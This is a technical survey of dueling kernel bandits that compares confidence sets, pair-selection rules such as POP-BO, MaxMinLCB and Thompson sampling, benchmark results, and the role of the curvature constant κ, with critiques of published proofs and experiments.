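The usual explanation is that the eigenvalues double under the zero-mean condition. The kernel k can be written as a sum of terms μᵢeᵢ(x)eᵢ(x'), with eigenvalues μᵢ and orthogonal eigenfunctions eᵢ of mean square 1. The dueling kernel has the same weights but replaces eᵢ(x) with the difference eᵢ(x) − eᵢ(x'). Pásztor and colleagues calculate that the mean square of this difference over all pairs is 2(1 − bᵢ²), where bᵢ is the mean of eᵢ. If every bᵢ is zero, the differences remain orthogonal and have mean square 2. Rescaling them to mean square 1 moves the factor 2 into the eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue doubles. In the earlier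 example of a circle, the constant eigenfunction drops out and the eigenvalues of all the others double.

Kayal and colleagues base their conclusion about the growth of Γ(T) on the fact that doubling doesn't change how fast the eigenvalues decay. The conclusion is right, but the argument has the gap that Janz and colleagues identified, because eigenvalue decay alone does not determine the worst case.

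A more direct argument does not use eigenfunctions, so it holds whether or not they have mean zero. Suppose a learner has a score for each of the two options in T pairs, with noise variance λ/2 per score. Subtracting the scores in each pair gives T noisy utility differences with noise variance λ. Subtraction cannot create information, so the T differences reveal at most as much as 2T scores with half the noise variance. According to Janz and colleagues, the growth rates depend only on the number of observations divided by the noise variance. Moving to pairs multiplies this ratio by at most 4, which raises the Matérn bound by a factor of less than 4 and leaves its exponent unchanged.

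### What a small information gain leaves open

Γ(T) is a maximum over all possible queries, so it applies even when the learner chooses each pair based on earlier answers. It can also overestimate the difficulty, because the most informative queries spread over the whole domain, while a learner looking for the best option soon concentrates on a small part of it. Srinivas and colleagues call purely exploratory queries wasteful for this reason. The derivation above can use the log-determinant of the duels actually held instead of Γ(T), and this may be much smaller.

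A more serious limitation is that the formula includes neither the true utility nor the answers. In the earlier linear fit to room temperatures, the linear kernel has a single feature, so Γ(T) grows only like ½ log T, about as slowly as possible. With the temperatures rescaled to a range of length 1 and λ = 4, a learner that holds 1,000 duels between 17 and 25 degrees and gets evenly split answers will estimate that 21 and 17 degrees are also equally good, with a width of 0.03. The true difference in utility is 4, more than 120 times that width. The widths shrink because the learner has asked many questions, whether or not its kernel can represent the true utility.

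A learner also cannot choose among suitable kernels by their information gain alone. Widening the bandwidth γ of a squared-exponential kernel from 2 to 20 degrees cannot increase Γ(T), because it has the same effect as shrinking the domain to a tenth of its length. But it raises the norm of the smoothest function with value +1 at 21 degrees and −1 at 22 from 3.0 to 28. The norm bound B must rise to match, and β rises with B, so the regret bound may get worse even as Γ(T) falls.

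## Confidence sets from binary answers

The regret bound also needs a value for β, the number of widths by which an estimate may be wrong. The resulting intervals must hold for every pair at once. If they failed for a few pairs, a learner looking for the highest plausible utility would tend to choose the options it overestimates. The intervals must also hold after every duel, because the learner acts on them each time.

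Queries that depend on earlier answers also complicate estimation. Suppose two options are equally good, and the learner compares them once and repeats the duel only if the first option won. The first option's share of wins is then 37.5% on average instead of 50%, because the learner never runs a second duel that could offset an initial loss.

Let h(z) be the true utility difference for a pair z, and ĥ(z) the logistic estimate. The goal is a β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

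|s(ĥ(z)) − s(h(z))| ≤ βσ(z) for all pairs z and after every duel.

With numerical scores, the estimate is a weighted sum of the observations, and the weights depend only on the queries. Its error is therefore a weighted sum of the noise plus a bias from the penalty, and standard proofs bound the two separately. The logistic fit has no such formula because its coefficients depend on the fit itself. Pásztor and colleagues point out that the confidence intervals for regression are therefore not valid for it.

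### The gradient ellipsoid

Pásztor and colleagues get around the missing formula by working with the gradient of the loss. Write φ(z) for the feature difference of a pair, θ for the true weights and θ̂ for the fitted ones. The gradient is zero at the minimum, which gives

g(θ̂) = Σᵢ yᵢφ(zᵢ), where g(w) = Σᵢ s(w·φ(zᵢ))φ(zᵢ) + λw.

So although θ̂ has no formula, g(θ̂) is linear in the answers. Subtracting g(θ) leaves

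g(θ̂) − g(θ) = Σᵢ εᵢφ(zᵢ) − λθ,

where εᵢ = yᵢ − s(h(zᵢ)) is the noise in the i-th answer. However the learner chose zᵢ, this noise has mean zero given everything that happened before. A concentration inequality for such sequences bounds the noise sum at all times simultaneously. It allows more accumulated noise in directions of feature space that the learner has queried often. As a result, g(θ̂) lies in an ellipsoid around g(θ) whose radius is ½√(2Γ(t) + 2 log(1/δ)), plus a term for the penalty.

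The last step converts this back to utilities. By the mean value theorem, g(θ̂) − g(θ) is a matrix times θ̂ − θ. The matrix contains slopes of the sigmoid, which are at least 1/κ, so a small difference in g implies a small difference in the weights. The result is

β = B + ½√[(2κ/λ)(Γ(t) + log(1/δ))].

The term B accounts for the bias from the penalty, and the square root accounts for the noise. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) uses a sharper version for comparisons between whole sequences of decisions, and this version depends less strongly on κ.

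For B = 1, κ = 9.5, λ = 1, δ = 0.1 and Γ = 50, β is 16.8. When B = 1, no win rate can exceed 88%, which is 0.38 above an even chance, so the width must fall below 0.38/16.8 = 0.023 before the interval can show that one option is better than another. Reaching that width takes more than 18,000 duels if the learner compares only that pair.

The constants are loose, however, because the proof allows for a fitted function whose norm exceeds B and bounds the error of every function in the confidence set, not just the fitted one. If the fitted function has norm at most B, the same steps give a multiplier a quarter as large, or 4.2 in the example.

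### The likelihood-ratio set

Xu and colleagues don't use an estimate plus or minus a width. They keep every utility that explains the answers almost as well as the best one does. If ℓ(u) is the log-likelihood of the answers under a utility u, the confidence set contains all u with norm at most B and

ℓ(u) ≥ max ℓ − β₁, where β₁ = √[32tB² log(π²t²N/(6δ))] + Cεt.

Here C is a constant and N is the covering number, the smallest number of functions such that every utility with norm at most B stays within ε of at least one of them at every point. Xu and colleagues set ε = 1/T.

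The threshold allows for the possibility that a wrong utility fits the answers better than the true one by chance. For any single utility, this advantage is rarely much larger than √t. Since there are infinitely many utilities, the bound has to hold for N representatives at once, and the term Cεt accounts for the distance from any utility to the nearest representative. According to Pásztor and colleagues, log N grows at the same rate as Γ(T).

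To get an interval for a pair, the learner finds the largest and smallest values of u(x) − u(x') in the set. This is a convex problem with one variable for each option involved. The calculation uses neither κ nor a width, and it gives the interval [0, 0] for an option paired with itself. The regret proof, however, converts the set into a multiple of a width, with a multiplier of order (TΓ)^(1/4). The multiplier for the gradient ellipsoid is of order √Γ, which is smaller by a factor of (T/Γ)^(1/4).

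In practice the threshold is very large. With B = 1, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 duels, β₁ is at least 729, even if N is 1. A constant utility, under which all options are equally good, gives each answer probability 1/2, so its log-likelihood is about −693. The maximum log-likelihood is at most 0, so the gap between the two is at most about 693, which is below the threshold. The confidence set therefore includes the constant utility whatever the answers are.

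Ben Yahmed and colleagues use the same kind of set with a threshold that has no factor √t:

5/2 + 60(2B + 1) log[N(e + log(1 + t))/δ].

In the newer threshold, N counts loss functions instead of utilities. The difference between two utilities' log-likelihoods fluctuates less when the utilities make similar predictions, and accounting for this removes the √t. With N = 1 again, the newer threshold is 825 after 1,000 duels and 895 after 100,000, compared with 729 and about 9,100 for the older one. With a realistic N, the newer threshold needs even more duels to become the smaller of the two, because log N multiplies its large constant directly.

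### Choosing queries before seeing the answers

Kayal and colleagues avoid the dependence between queries and answers. Their learner divides the duels into batches. Within a batch it always picks the widest pair, and since widths do not depend on answers, it could write down the whole batch in advance. For one fixed pair at the end of a batch, they state the multiplier

β = ¼[B + ½√((2κ/λ) log(2/δ))].

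The information gain Γ no longer appears. An example with d independent noise terms of typical size 1 shows why. Suppose they are added with weights whose squares sum to 1. If the weights are fixed beforehand, the weighted sum also has typical size 1. If they are chosen after the noise is seen, the sum can reach about √d. An adaptive learner falls between these cases, because its later queries change the weights on earlier answers, and the noise in those answers has already influenced the learner. The proof for the gradient ellipsoid covers the worst case by bounding the noise in all directions at once, and Γ roughly counts those directions.

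The learner pays for this by reacting late. For 10,000 duels, the longest batch has 5,625, and the learner cannot use any of their answers until the batch ends. Each batch also starts from an empty data set, so the new intervals ignore all earlier answers. Finally, the formula covers a single pair at a single time. For all pairs among |X| options and all R batches, Kayal and colleagues use

β = ¼[B + √((κ/λ) log(2R|X|/δ))].

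A continuous range of options has to be replaced by a fine grid, which makes log |X| grow in proportion to the dimension.

The table compares the multipliers for the earlier example (B = 1, κ = 9.5, λ = 1, δ = 0.1, Γ = 50).

| Interval | Where it holds | β |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ellipsoid, as published | All pairs, after every duel | 16.8 |
| Gradient ellipsoid, if the fit has norm at most B | All pairs, after every duel | 4.2 |
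| Batch interval | All pairs among 1,000 options, after each of 5 batches | 2.9 |
| Batch interval | One pair, after one batch | 1.2 |

Most of the difference between 16.8 and 2.9 comes from loose constants. The factor √Γ matters more for rough kernels and long runs. If Γ were 1,000, the 4.2 would become 17.5, while the batch interval's multiplier would remain 2.9.

However, the proof of the batch interval has a gap. Kayal and colleagues write the error as a weighted sum of the noise and apply a bound for sums with fixed weights. In kernel regression, the weights are fixed once the queries are. In the logistic fit, they contain the matrix of sigmoid slopes, which depends on the fitted utility and therefore on the answers. Evaluating the slopes at the true utility would fix the weights but leave a remainder, which the proof does not bound. The remainder is probably small once the fit is close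 to the truth, but until someone proves this, the saving of √Γ is less secure for duels than for numerical scores.

### Is the cost of adaptive queries real?

Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) proved in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* that the factor √Γ is unavoidable in general for numerical scores. Researchers had long suspected that it was an artefact of the proofs. In their example, each option has two coordinates, a and b, and the true function is −Ba. The kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in a and a rough periodic kernel in b. The querying rule queries evenly spaced values of b 20 times each, each time choosing a according to the noise in earlier observations, so that the noise distorts the estimated slope in a. At a test point fixed in advance, the error is at least of order B + √Γ widths (for fixed noise and λ) with probability at least 6/11.

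So no multiplier that grows only logarithmically with the number of queries is valid for every kernel and querying rule. But the rule in the example recovers the noise by subtracting the true function from the observations, which no real learner could do. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open whether the same happens with Matérn or squared-exponential kernels, and their proof is for normal noise, not binary answers. They also note that the best regret bounds for numerical scores come from algorithms that collect data in batches or eliminate options, which fits their result.

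When the noise is normal, data thinning is another way to separate choosing queries from computing intervals. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2026) uses this technique, which adds artificial noise to split an observation into two independent ones. The learner can then choose queries with one and compute intervals with the other. This does not work for duels, because a single binary answer cannot be split into two independent parts that both carry information about the win probability.

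### The same rule with four confidence sets

The experiment by Pásztor and colleagues with a fixed reference option isolates the effect of the confidence set, because all the learners use the same optimistic rule. The learners included the kernelized logistic fit, kernel regression, the linear logistic model and one with a separate interval for each option. The table gives the average total shortfall in win probability over the 2,000 rounds for the Ackley function, which has many local peaks, and six other test functions.

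| Utility | Kernelized logistic | Kernel regression | Independent options | Linear logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 24.0 | 96.4 | 479.6 | 1,810.3 |
| Branin | 75.2 | 44.8 | 142.4 | 1,810.3 |
| Eggholder | 167.1 | 152.3 | 559.6 | 1,041.0 |
| Hölder | 57.4 | 150.4 | 426.3 | 105.6 |
| Matyas | 36.6 | 50.2 | 138.0 | 920.5 |
| Michalewicz | 283.9 | 175.5 | 566.4 | 1,810.3 |
| Rosenbrock | 8.9 | 26.1 | 76.1 | 897.0 |

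On the Ackley function, the kernelized logistic learner had a quarter of the regret of kernel regression and a twentieth of the regret of the learner with independent options. The linear learner had the largest possible regret, so it must have chosen the worst option in every round. Utilities in the experiment range from −3 to 3, which limits the loss to s(3) − s(−3) = 0.905 per round, or 1,810.3 over 2,000 rounds.

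Results on the other functions are more mixed. Kernel regression had lower average regret on Branin, Eggholder and Michalewicz. The two kernel methods differ by more than two standard errors on only four functions. The logistic fit did better on Ackley, Hölder and Rosenbrock, and regression did better on Michalewicz. Pásztor and colleagues also tuned more settings for the logistic learner, searching over λ and B in addition to the kernel parameters. The advantage of sharing information between similar options is much clearer than the advantage of the logistic fit over regression.

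### What the user must know, and what the experiments used

Calculating β from the formula for the gradient ellipsoid requires knowing the kernel, including its bandwidth, as well as B and κ. The BTL model must also be correct, because otherwise the noise εᵢ may not have mean zero. A bound B implies a bound on κ. Utility gaps can be as large as 2B, which gives κ = 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B), or 9.5 for B = 1, 57 for B = 2 and 405 for B = 3. Pásztor and colleagues define κ using gaps only up to B, which gives 22 instead of 405 for B = 3. That is enough when every option is compared with a reference of utility zero, but not for duels between arbitrary options. The likelihood-ratio sets need the kernel, B and the BTL model, but not κ.

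Pásztor and colleagues did not use these formulas in their experiments. They set β = 1 for both kernel methods in the comparison above, so the comparison tests the estimates and widths but not the multiplier from their theorem. The utilities reach 3 and −3, so B must be at least 3, and the published β is always at least B. Even the version a quarter as large exceeds 1 for every λ they tried. Their search also included B = 1 and B = 2, which are too small for these utilities, and λ = 0, which makes β infinite.

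Kayal and colleagues also set β = 1 on synthetic functions. For the restaurant data, they tried five values and chose 0.1 for their own algorithm and 2 for Pásztor and colleagues' algorithm. With their λ of 0.05, B = 3 and δ = 0.1, their own formula gives about 9.5 in the later batches, 95 times the value they used. Xu and colleagues set β₁ = 1 in an illustration of their confidence set with at most 15 duels. Their formula gives at least 63 for 15 duels, even with B = 1, N = 1 and δ = 0.1.

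The theorems do not cover any of these choices. The intervals may still have contained the true values most of the time, because the formulas allow for the worst case, but the experiments measured regret and not how often the intervals held. Choosing β by its regret is possible only in a simulation, where the true utilities are known. Someone working with real annotators would have to choose β before collecting the answers, and could not check afterwards whether another value would have led to lower regret.

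## Rules for choosing the pair

A learner that has estimates and intervals must still choose which two options to duel. Fauvel and Chalk note in *Efficient exploration in binary and preferential Bayesian optimization* (2021) that if it chooses both by estimated utility, the same option fills both slots and the answer is random. Choosing the pair with the widest interval guarantees an informative answer, but both options may be bad.

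Suppose a learner estimates the utilities of three options A, B and C at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3. The table below gives its intervals for the differences between these utilities when β = 1. The last column gives the average regret of each duel if the estimates are correct.

| Pair | Estimated difference | Width | Interval | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.10 |
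| A over C | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 to 1.5 | 0.35 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 to 1.4 | 0.45 |

Any of A, B and C could still be the best. Dueling A against itself adds no regret if the estimates are right, but it can never show that B is better. The most uncertain comparison is between B and C, but that duel adds the most regret and leaves out A, the likely winner.

### POP-BO: keep the last option

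The algorithm of Xu and colleagues, POP-BO, fixes one slot in advance. The reference option x' is the one that the learner added in the previous round, and the new option is

x = argmax over x of max over u of [u(x) − u(x')],

where u ranges over the utilities in the likelihood-ratio set. In other words, the learner picks the option that could beat the reference by the most. If it added C in the last round, the upper ends of the intervals against C are 1.5 for A and 1.4 for B, so it duels A against C. In the next round A becomes the reference. If the intervals have barely changed, the learner then picks B, which could beat A by 0.3, over C, which could beat it by only 0.1.

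Reusing the last option can also save money. When the options are room temperatures, people have to sit in a room before they can judge its temperature. If they still remember the previous one, they only have to try one new temperature for each duel.

The regret proof is short. Write U(x) for the upper end of the interval for f(x) − f(x'). If the intervals hold, f(x*) − f(x') is at most U(x*), which is at most U(x) because the learner chose x to maximise U. But U(x) exceeds the true difference f(x) − f(x') by at most the length of the interval. It follows that

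f(x*) − f(x) ≤ 2βσ(x, x').

Apart from the first and last rounds, each option appears once as the new option and once as the reference, so the same bound covers both slots. Summing the widths gives regret of order β√(TΓ(T)). For the likelihood-ratio set, the multiplier β is of order (TΓ(T))^(1/4), so the regret is of order (TΓ(T))^(3/4), the bound that Xu and colleagues prove. The 3/4 exponent therefore comes from the confidence set, not from how POP-BO chooses pairs. For the gradient ellipsoid, β is of order √(Γ(T)), and the same argument gives Γ(T)√T.

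Xu and colleagues also compared POP-BO with three heuristics on seven standard test functions. After 30 duels, averaged over 30 runs, POP-BO recommended a better option than all three heuristics on six functions, although the spread between runs was often larger than its lead. It needed 9% of the computing time of González and colleagues' dueling Thompson sampling.

### MaxMinLCB: a leader and a follower

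Pásztor and colleagues choose both options in one calculation. Their algorithm, MaxMinLCB, uses the lower end of the interval for the probability that x beats x':

L(x, x') = s(ĥ(x, x')) − βσ(x, x').

For each candidate x, the learner finds the opponent x' with the smallest L(x, x'). It then picks the x for which this smallest value is largest. Both options must be plausible winners, meaning that the upper end of each one's interval is at least 1/2 against every rival. This structure is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates a follower's reply.

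The leader is an option that does well even under pessimistic assumptions. The follower is the leader's strongest potential rival, either because its estimated utility is high or because the learner knows little about it. In the example, each option's lowest interval endpoint is −0.3 for A (against B), −0.7 for B (against A) and −1.5 for C (against A), so the learner picks A as leader and B as follower. The learner is less certain about C, but A's estimated lead over C is large enough that B is the stronger potential rival. These figures are utility differences instead of win probabilities, but both give the same pair here.

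Pásztor and colleagues prove that the dueling regret is of order κ²Γ√T. Their proof contains a mistake that is easy to repair. They try to show that the leader's width against x* is at most its width against the follower, but in one of two cases they use an inequality in the wrong direction. The claim can fail, for example when the leader's win probability lies between 0.40 and 0.52 against the follower and between 0.45 and 0.95 against x*.

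A more direct proof needs no comparison of widths. The leader's true chance of beating x* is at least L(x, x*), which is at least L(x, x') because the follower minimises L. Since the leader is a plausible winner, L(x, x') is at most 2βσ(x, x') below 1/2. The leader therefore falls short of x* by at most 2βσ in win probability. The follower falls short of the leader by at most another 2βσ, so the dueling regret, which averages the two arms' shortfalls from x*, is at most 3βσ. The published proof has 2 + κ/2 in place of the 3, so the repair also improves the order of the bound to κΓ√T.

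Neither version relies on the leader maximising anything. The bound would still hold if the learner drew the leader at random from the plausible winners and chose the follower as before, so experiments would have to show any advantage of the full game.

### Thompson sampling: draw two utilities

Thompson sampling replaces intervals with random draws. The learner draws a utility function that is consistent with what it knows and picks the option that is best under that function. Options that are probably good, or might be, get picked often. Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, apply this to duels with two independent draws per round, one for each slot:

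x = argmax h̃₁(x, x₀) and x' = argmax h̃₂(x', x₀).

Here h̃₁ and h̃₂ are draws from a Gaussian process on pairs, with the logistic fit ĥ as its mean and the width times an exploration factor v as its standard deviation. The anchor x₀ is an arbitrary fixed option against which the learner scores all candidates.

The choice of anchor makes no difference. Every draw is a difference of utilities, h̃(x, x') = f̃(x) − f̃(x'), so changing the anchor shifts all scores by the same amount. To prove this, Lazzaro and colleagues define f̃(x) as h̃(x, x₀) and consider the discrepancy h̃(x, x') − f̃(x) + f̃(x'). Its mean is zero because the logistic fit is a difference of utilities, and its variance is zero because the covariance after any number of duels keeps the four-term form of a dueling kernel. Since the discrepancy is normally distributed, it is therefore always zero.

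The option whose interval has the highest upper end can depend on the anchor. In the example, it is B if the anchor is A, but A if the anchor is B or C. An optimistic learner must therefore choose an anchor, and POP-BO keeps the last option for this purpose. Thompson sampling chooses both options in the pair the same way and needs only two searches through single options.

If v equals the confidence multiplier β, the dueling regret is of order β√(TΓ(T)) up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Since β grows like √Γ, this again gives Γ√T, the same order as for Thompson sampling with numerical scores. The proof bounds the loss in each duel by three widths, one for the chosen pair and one for x* against each member of that pair. Only the widths of the chosen pairs have a bounded sum. To control the other two, Lazzaro and colleagues show that each draw has a constant probability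 of picking an option that is still sufficiently uncertain, so on average the chosen pair cannot be much narrower than the pairs that matter. This argument leads to a large constant. Apart from a term that soon vanishes, the expected dueling regret in round t is at most about 21 times the width times a multiplier of order β√log(t/δ). The corresponding bound for MaxMinLCB is 3βσ.

In the example, suppose that v = 1 and the drawn utilities of A, B and C are independent, with variances 0.04, 0.21 and 0.60. These assumptions reproduce the widths in the table. A then has the highest utility in 54% of draws, B in 30% and C in 16%. The learner duels A against B in about 33% of rounds, A against C in 17% and B against C in 10%. In the remaining 41%, both draws have the same winner, so the learner duels an option against itself and learns nothing. A larger v makes this less frequent but leads to more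 duels between poor options.

### Rules based on information

The maximum-information rule selects the two plausible winners whose comparison has the widest confidence interval. In the example, all three options are plausible, so it selects B and C. Excluding implausible options limits the loss. If the intervals hold, x* is a plausible winner, so no plausible winner has a wider interval against x* than the chosen pair has, and the loss is again at most a multiple of βσ. Pásztor and colleagues extend this rule from linear utilities to kernels and prove a bound of order κΓ√T. Kayal and colleagues use the same rule to choose their batches.

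Fauvel and Chalk instead duel the option with the highest estimated utility against the opponent for which the win probability has the highest variance, here A against C. This variance can be small even when the utility interval is wide. For example, if a utility difference is 6 ± 1, the win probability lies between 99.3% and 99.9%, so one answer reveals very little. In tests on 34 functions, their rules outperformed earlier heuristics, but Fauvel and Chalk did not prove a regret bound.

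Information-directed sampling weighs the expected loss against the information. Kirschner and Krause developed a version for duels that also starts from the option x̂ with the highest estimate. Let g be the largest amount by which any option could still beat x̂, which is 0.3 in the example, because of B. The estimated loss of an option x is Δ(x) = g + f̂(x̂) − f̂(x). The learner duels x̂ against x with probability p and x̂ against itself otherwise, and chooses x and p to minimise

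[(1 − p)g + pΔ(x)]² / [p log(1 + σ²(x̂, x)/λ)],

where λ is again the entire noise variance. The numerator is the squared estimated loss and the denominator is the expected information, up to a constant factor. With λ = 1, the best score for B is 0.5²/0.223 = 1.12, at p = 1. For C the best score is 1.70, at p = 0.43, because C is so costly that the learner would rather query it less than half the time. The learner therefore duels A against B with certainty.

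Applying information-directed sampling directly to N options takes on the order of N⁴ steps per round. Kirschner and Krause's version takes on the order of N, so for a thousand options the number of steps falls from about 10¹² to about 1,000. Pásztor and colleagues prove a bound of order Γ√T for its logistic counterpart. All these rules except the widest-pair rule choose one option before the other or choose the two independently. GINOP, from Ben Yahmed and colleagues, instead maximises a single score for the whole pair.

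### What the bounds leave undecided

Given the same intervals, the bounds for all these rules except Fauvel and Chalk's grow at the same rate in T, Γ√T, so the bounds offer little help in choosing a rule. They are also sublinear only for quite smooth utilities. For a Matérn kernel in d dimensions, Γ√T is sublinear only if d < 2ν, and POP-BO's published (ΓT)^(3/4) only if d < ν. With ν = 2.5, the first condition allows up to four dimensions and the second only two. Pásztor and colleagues state that their bound is sublinear for Matérn kernels but do not mention this restriction.

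Intervals that are too narrow can cause a permanent error. Suppose β is fixed and a good but suboptimal option has intervals above zero against every rival. POP-BO, MaxMinLCB, the maximum-information rule and information-directed sampling all duel this option against itself. That duel changes neither the estimates nor the widths, so the learner repeats it forever. In the theorems, β grows over time, which eventually widens the intervals enough for the learner to try other pairs, but the experiments used fixed values. Thompson sampling does not get stuck, because every option that is still uncertain keeps some chance of ranking first in a random sample.

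### The eight-problem benchmark

Pásztor and colleagues compared six rules, all with the same logistic fit and the same kind of interval. Two of them, Doubler and RUCB, are older optimistic rules. Doubler draws its reference option from those it used in an earlier period, and RUCB draws it at random from the plausible winners. POP-BO's rule appears as MultiSBM, the name of an earlier algorithm that chooses pairs the same way. The rules were tested on eight problems. Seven use the test functions from the same researchers' comparison of confidence sets, each on a grid of 100 points, and the eighth uses restaurant ratings. The table shows the total dueling regret after 2,000 duels, averaged over 20 random seeds.

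| Problem | MaxMinLCB | POP-BO's rule | Doubler | RUCB | Information-directed | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 56 | 65 | 72 | 84 | 111 | 120 |
| Eggholder | 113 | 134 | 154 | 213 | 141 | 230 |
| Michalewicz | 138 | 155 | 183 | 269 | 188 | 260 |
| Yelp | 175 | 199 | 263 | 214 | 255 | 409 |
| Branin | 104 | 89 | 114 | 101 | 163 | 340 |
| Matyas | 125 | 106 | 136 | 106 | 128 | 136 |
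| Rosenbrock | 27 | 25 | 44 | 58 | 58 | 109 |
| Hölder | 141 | 136 | 154 | 200 | 132 | 204 |

MaxMinLCB has the lowest regret on the first four problems, and POP-BO's rule has the lowest on Branin, Matyas (tied with RUCB) and Rosenbrock. Pásztor and colleagues conclude that MaxMinLCB consistently outperforms the other rules, but this claim is too strong. MaxMinLCB leads POP-BO's rule by more than two standard errors only on Ackley and Eggholder, and it trails by slightly more than two on Matyas. The differences on the other five problems, including Yelp, could easily be due to chance. A more cautious reading is that MaxMinLCB does better on functions with many local peaks, and that POP-BO's rule of keeping the last option is nearly as good overall and much simpler.

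The maximum-information rule has the highest regret, or ties for it, on seven of the eight problems, even though its published bound is better than MaxMinLCB's by a factor of κ. This is strong evidence against choosing queries by uncertainty alone when both options in a duel affect users. The evidence is weaker for a laboratory that only wants a good final recommendation, because the benchmark doesn't measure simple regret. The experiments also ran MaxMinLCB without restricting it to plausible winners, although the proof of its bound relies on that restriction. Pásztor and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds without it.

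For the restaurant problem, they selected restaurants in Philadelphia with at least 500 Yelp reviews and users who had reviewed at least 90 restaurants. This left 275 restaurants, 20 users and 2,563 reviews. They joined each restaurant's reviews into one text and converted it into a 32-dimensional vector with an OpenAI embedding model. A user's utility for a restaurant is the star rating from 1 to 5, and each user is a separate bandit problem.

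With 275 restaurants and 20 users there are 5,500 possible ratings, so more than half were missing. Pásztor and colleagues filled them in by collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's rating from those of users with similar tastes. They then simulated each user's answers to 2,000 questions, far more than most people would be willing to answer. For this they used the BTL model, under which a five-star restaurant beats a four-star one 73% of the time. The experiment shows that a kernel on text embeddings can guide the search when the utilities do not come from that kernel, but because the answers were simulated, it does not test whether the BTL model describes real diners.

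### Experiments with Thompson sampling

Lazzaro and colleagues compared their double-draw Thompson sampling rule with POP-BO, MaxMinLCB and Kayal and colleagues' elimination method, using 30 runs per problem and a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5. On a one-dimensional Ackley function with 40 options, Thompson sampling had much lower cumulative regret after 300 duels than POP-BO and the elimination method, and was competitive with MaxMinLCB. By the end, its regret on the current duel was lower than MaxMinLCB's.

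They also tested the methods on laboratory measurements of hydrogen yield for 63 catalysts made of silver, gold and zinc, taken from a public dataset. The yields, rescaled from 0 to 10, served as utilities, and the BTL model again produced the answers. After 800 duels, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret per duel of the four methods and cumulative regret similar to MaxMinLCB's. Results were similar in two further tests of 200 duels each, one on a function drawn from an RKHS and the other on 40 settings for training an image classifier.

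The comparison is slightly uneven because the three competitors used a fixed multiplier of 1, while the exploration factor v of Thompson sampling grew from about 1.5 in the first duel to 4.2 after 300 duels. Both choices depart from the theorems, and a larger multiplier might have changed the competitors' results. In the Ackley test, the stated length scale of 0.1 on a range from −5 to 5 gives neighbouring options a kernel similarity of only 0.06, so the algorithm must learn about each of the 40 options almost separately.

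Lazzaro and colleagues used the catalyst data to test when comparisons are worth collecting instead of numerical scores. For the same number of queries, Thompson sampling with scores had much lower regret than any of the dueling methods. The researchers then fixed a budget equal to the cost of 800 comparisons and let a score cost one, three, five or seven times as much as a comparison. At seven times the cost, the budget covers only 114 scores. Comparisons became the better choice once scores were sufficiently more expensive.

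## Lopsided comparisons and the curvature constant

The widths, the confidence multipliers and most of the regret bounds so far depend on the curvature constant

κ = max over x, x' of 1/s'(f(x) − f(x')),

where s' is the slope of the sigmoid. The slope equals the product of the two options' win rates, s(u)[1 − s(u)]. For two equally good options it is 1/4, so κ is never below 4. If utilities range over [−5, 5], the largest possible gap is 10 and, as Kayal and colleagues point out, κ exceeds 22,000.

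### What a lopsided duel reveals

Suppose a learner repeats one duel n times to estimate the utility gap u between the two options. The standard error of its estimate is about 1/√(n s'(u)), so the number of duels it needs for a given precision is proportional to 1/s'(u).

| Utility gap | Win rate of the better option | One over the slope | Duels needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
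| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | about 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | about 88,000 |

At a gap of 10, the worse option wins about once in 22,000 duels, and only these upsets show how large the gap is. The better option has a 96% chance of winning all of 1,000 duels. At a gap of 8, the chance is still 72%, so a perfect record hardly distinguishes the two gaps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, call this effect saturation. A model can be badly wrong about the size of a large gap and still predict the outcomes of duels almost perfectly.

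The same duel is excellent for ranking, since a single answer identifies the better option 99.995% of the time. A learner that only has to find the best option rarely needs to estimate how much worse a bad one is, so a large κ doesn't necessarily make the search harder.

The curvature constant κ enters the earlier bounds because their proofs assume the worst slope everywhere, both in the width formula and in the confidence multiplier. Pásztor and colleagues' published regret bound is of order κ²Γ√T, or κΓ√T with the repaired proof. For linear utilities with d features, Ben Yahmed and colleagues list three earlier algorithms with bounds of order κd√T. If κ is 22,000, κ√T exceeds T until T reaches about 485 million, so such a bound guarantees nothing before then.

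*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) argues that lopsided comparisons matter for language models, where one response often beats another almost every time. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human comparisons. Earlier bounds for collecting comparisons during this training grew exponentially with the range of the utility, and some researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable. The paper refutes the conjecture with an algorithm whose bound does not grow exponentially.

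### MR-LPF: discard the clear losers first

Kayal and colleagues' algorithm is called Multi-Round Learning from Preference-based Feedback, or MR-LPF. It removes κ from the leading term of the kernel bound by working in batches:

1. Among the options still in play, duel the pair with the largest width. Update the widths and repeat until the batch is complete.
2. Fit the logistic model to the answers from this batch.
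3. Discard every option x that has a surviving rival x' with s(ĥ(x, x')) + βσ(x, x') < 1/2. Even on an optimistic reading, such an option loses to x' more often than not.
4. Start the next batch with the remaining options and an empty data set.

The first batch has √T duels. Each later batch has √(NT) duels, where N is the size of the batch before it, until the budget runs out. Rounding up, a learner with 10,000 duels uses batches of 100, 1,000, 3,163, 5,625 and 112.

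These sizes equalise the regret bounds of the batches. After a batch of N duels, every surviving pair has a width of at most a constant times √(Γ(T)/N), so each duel in the next batch adds regret of at most a constant times β√(Γ(T)/N). The next batch has √(NT) duels, so its regret is at most a constant times β√(TΓ(T)), which does not depend on N. The number of batches grows very slowly, from five for 10,000 duels to six for a billion, so the total regret has the same order up to a small factor. However, the learner needs T in advance because the batch sizes depend on it.

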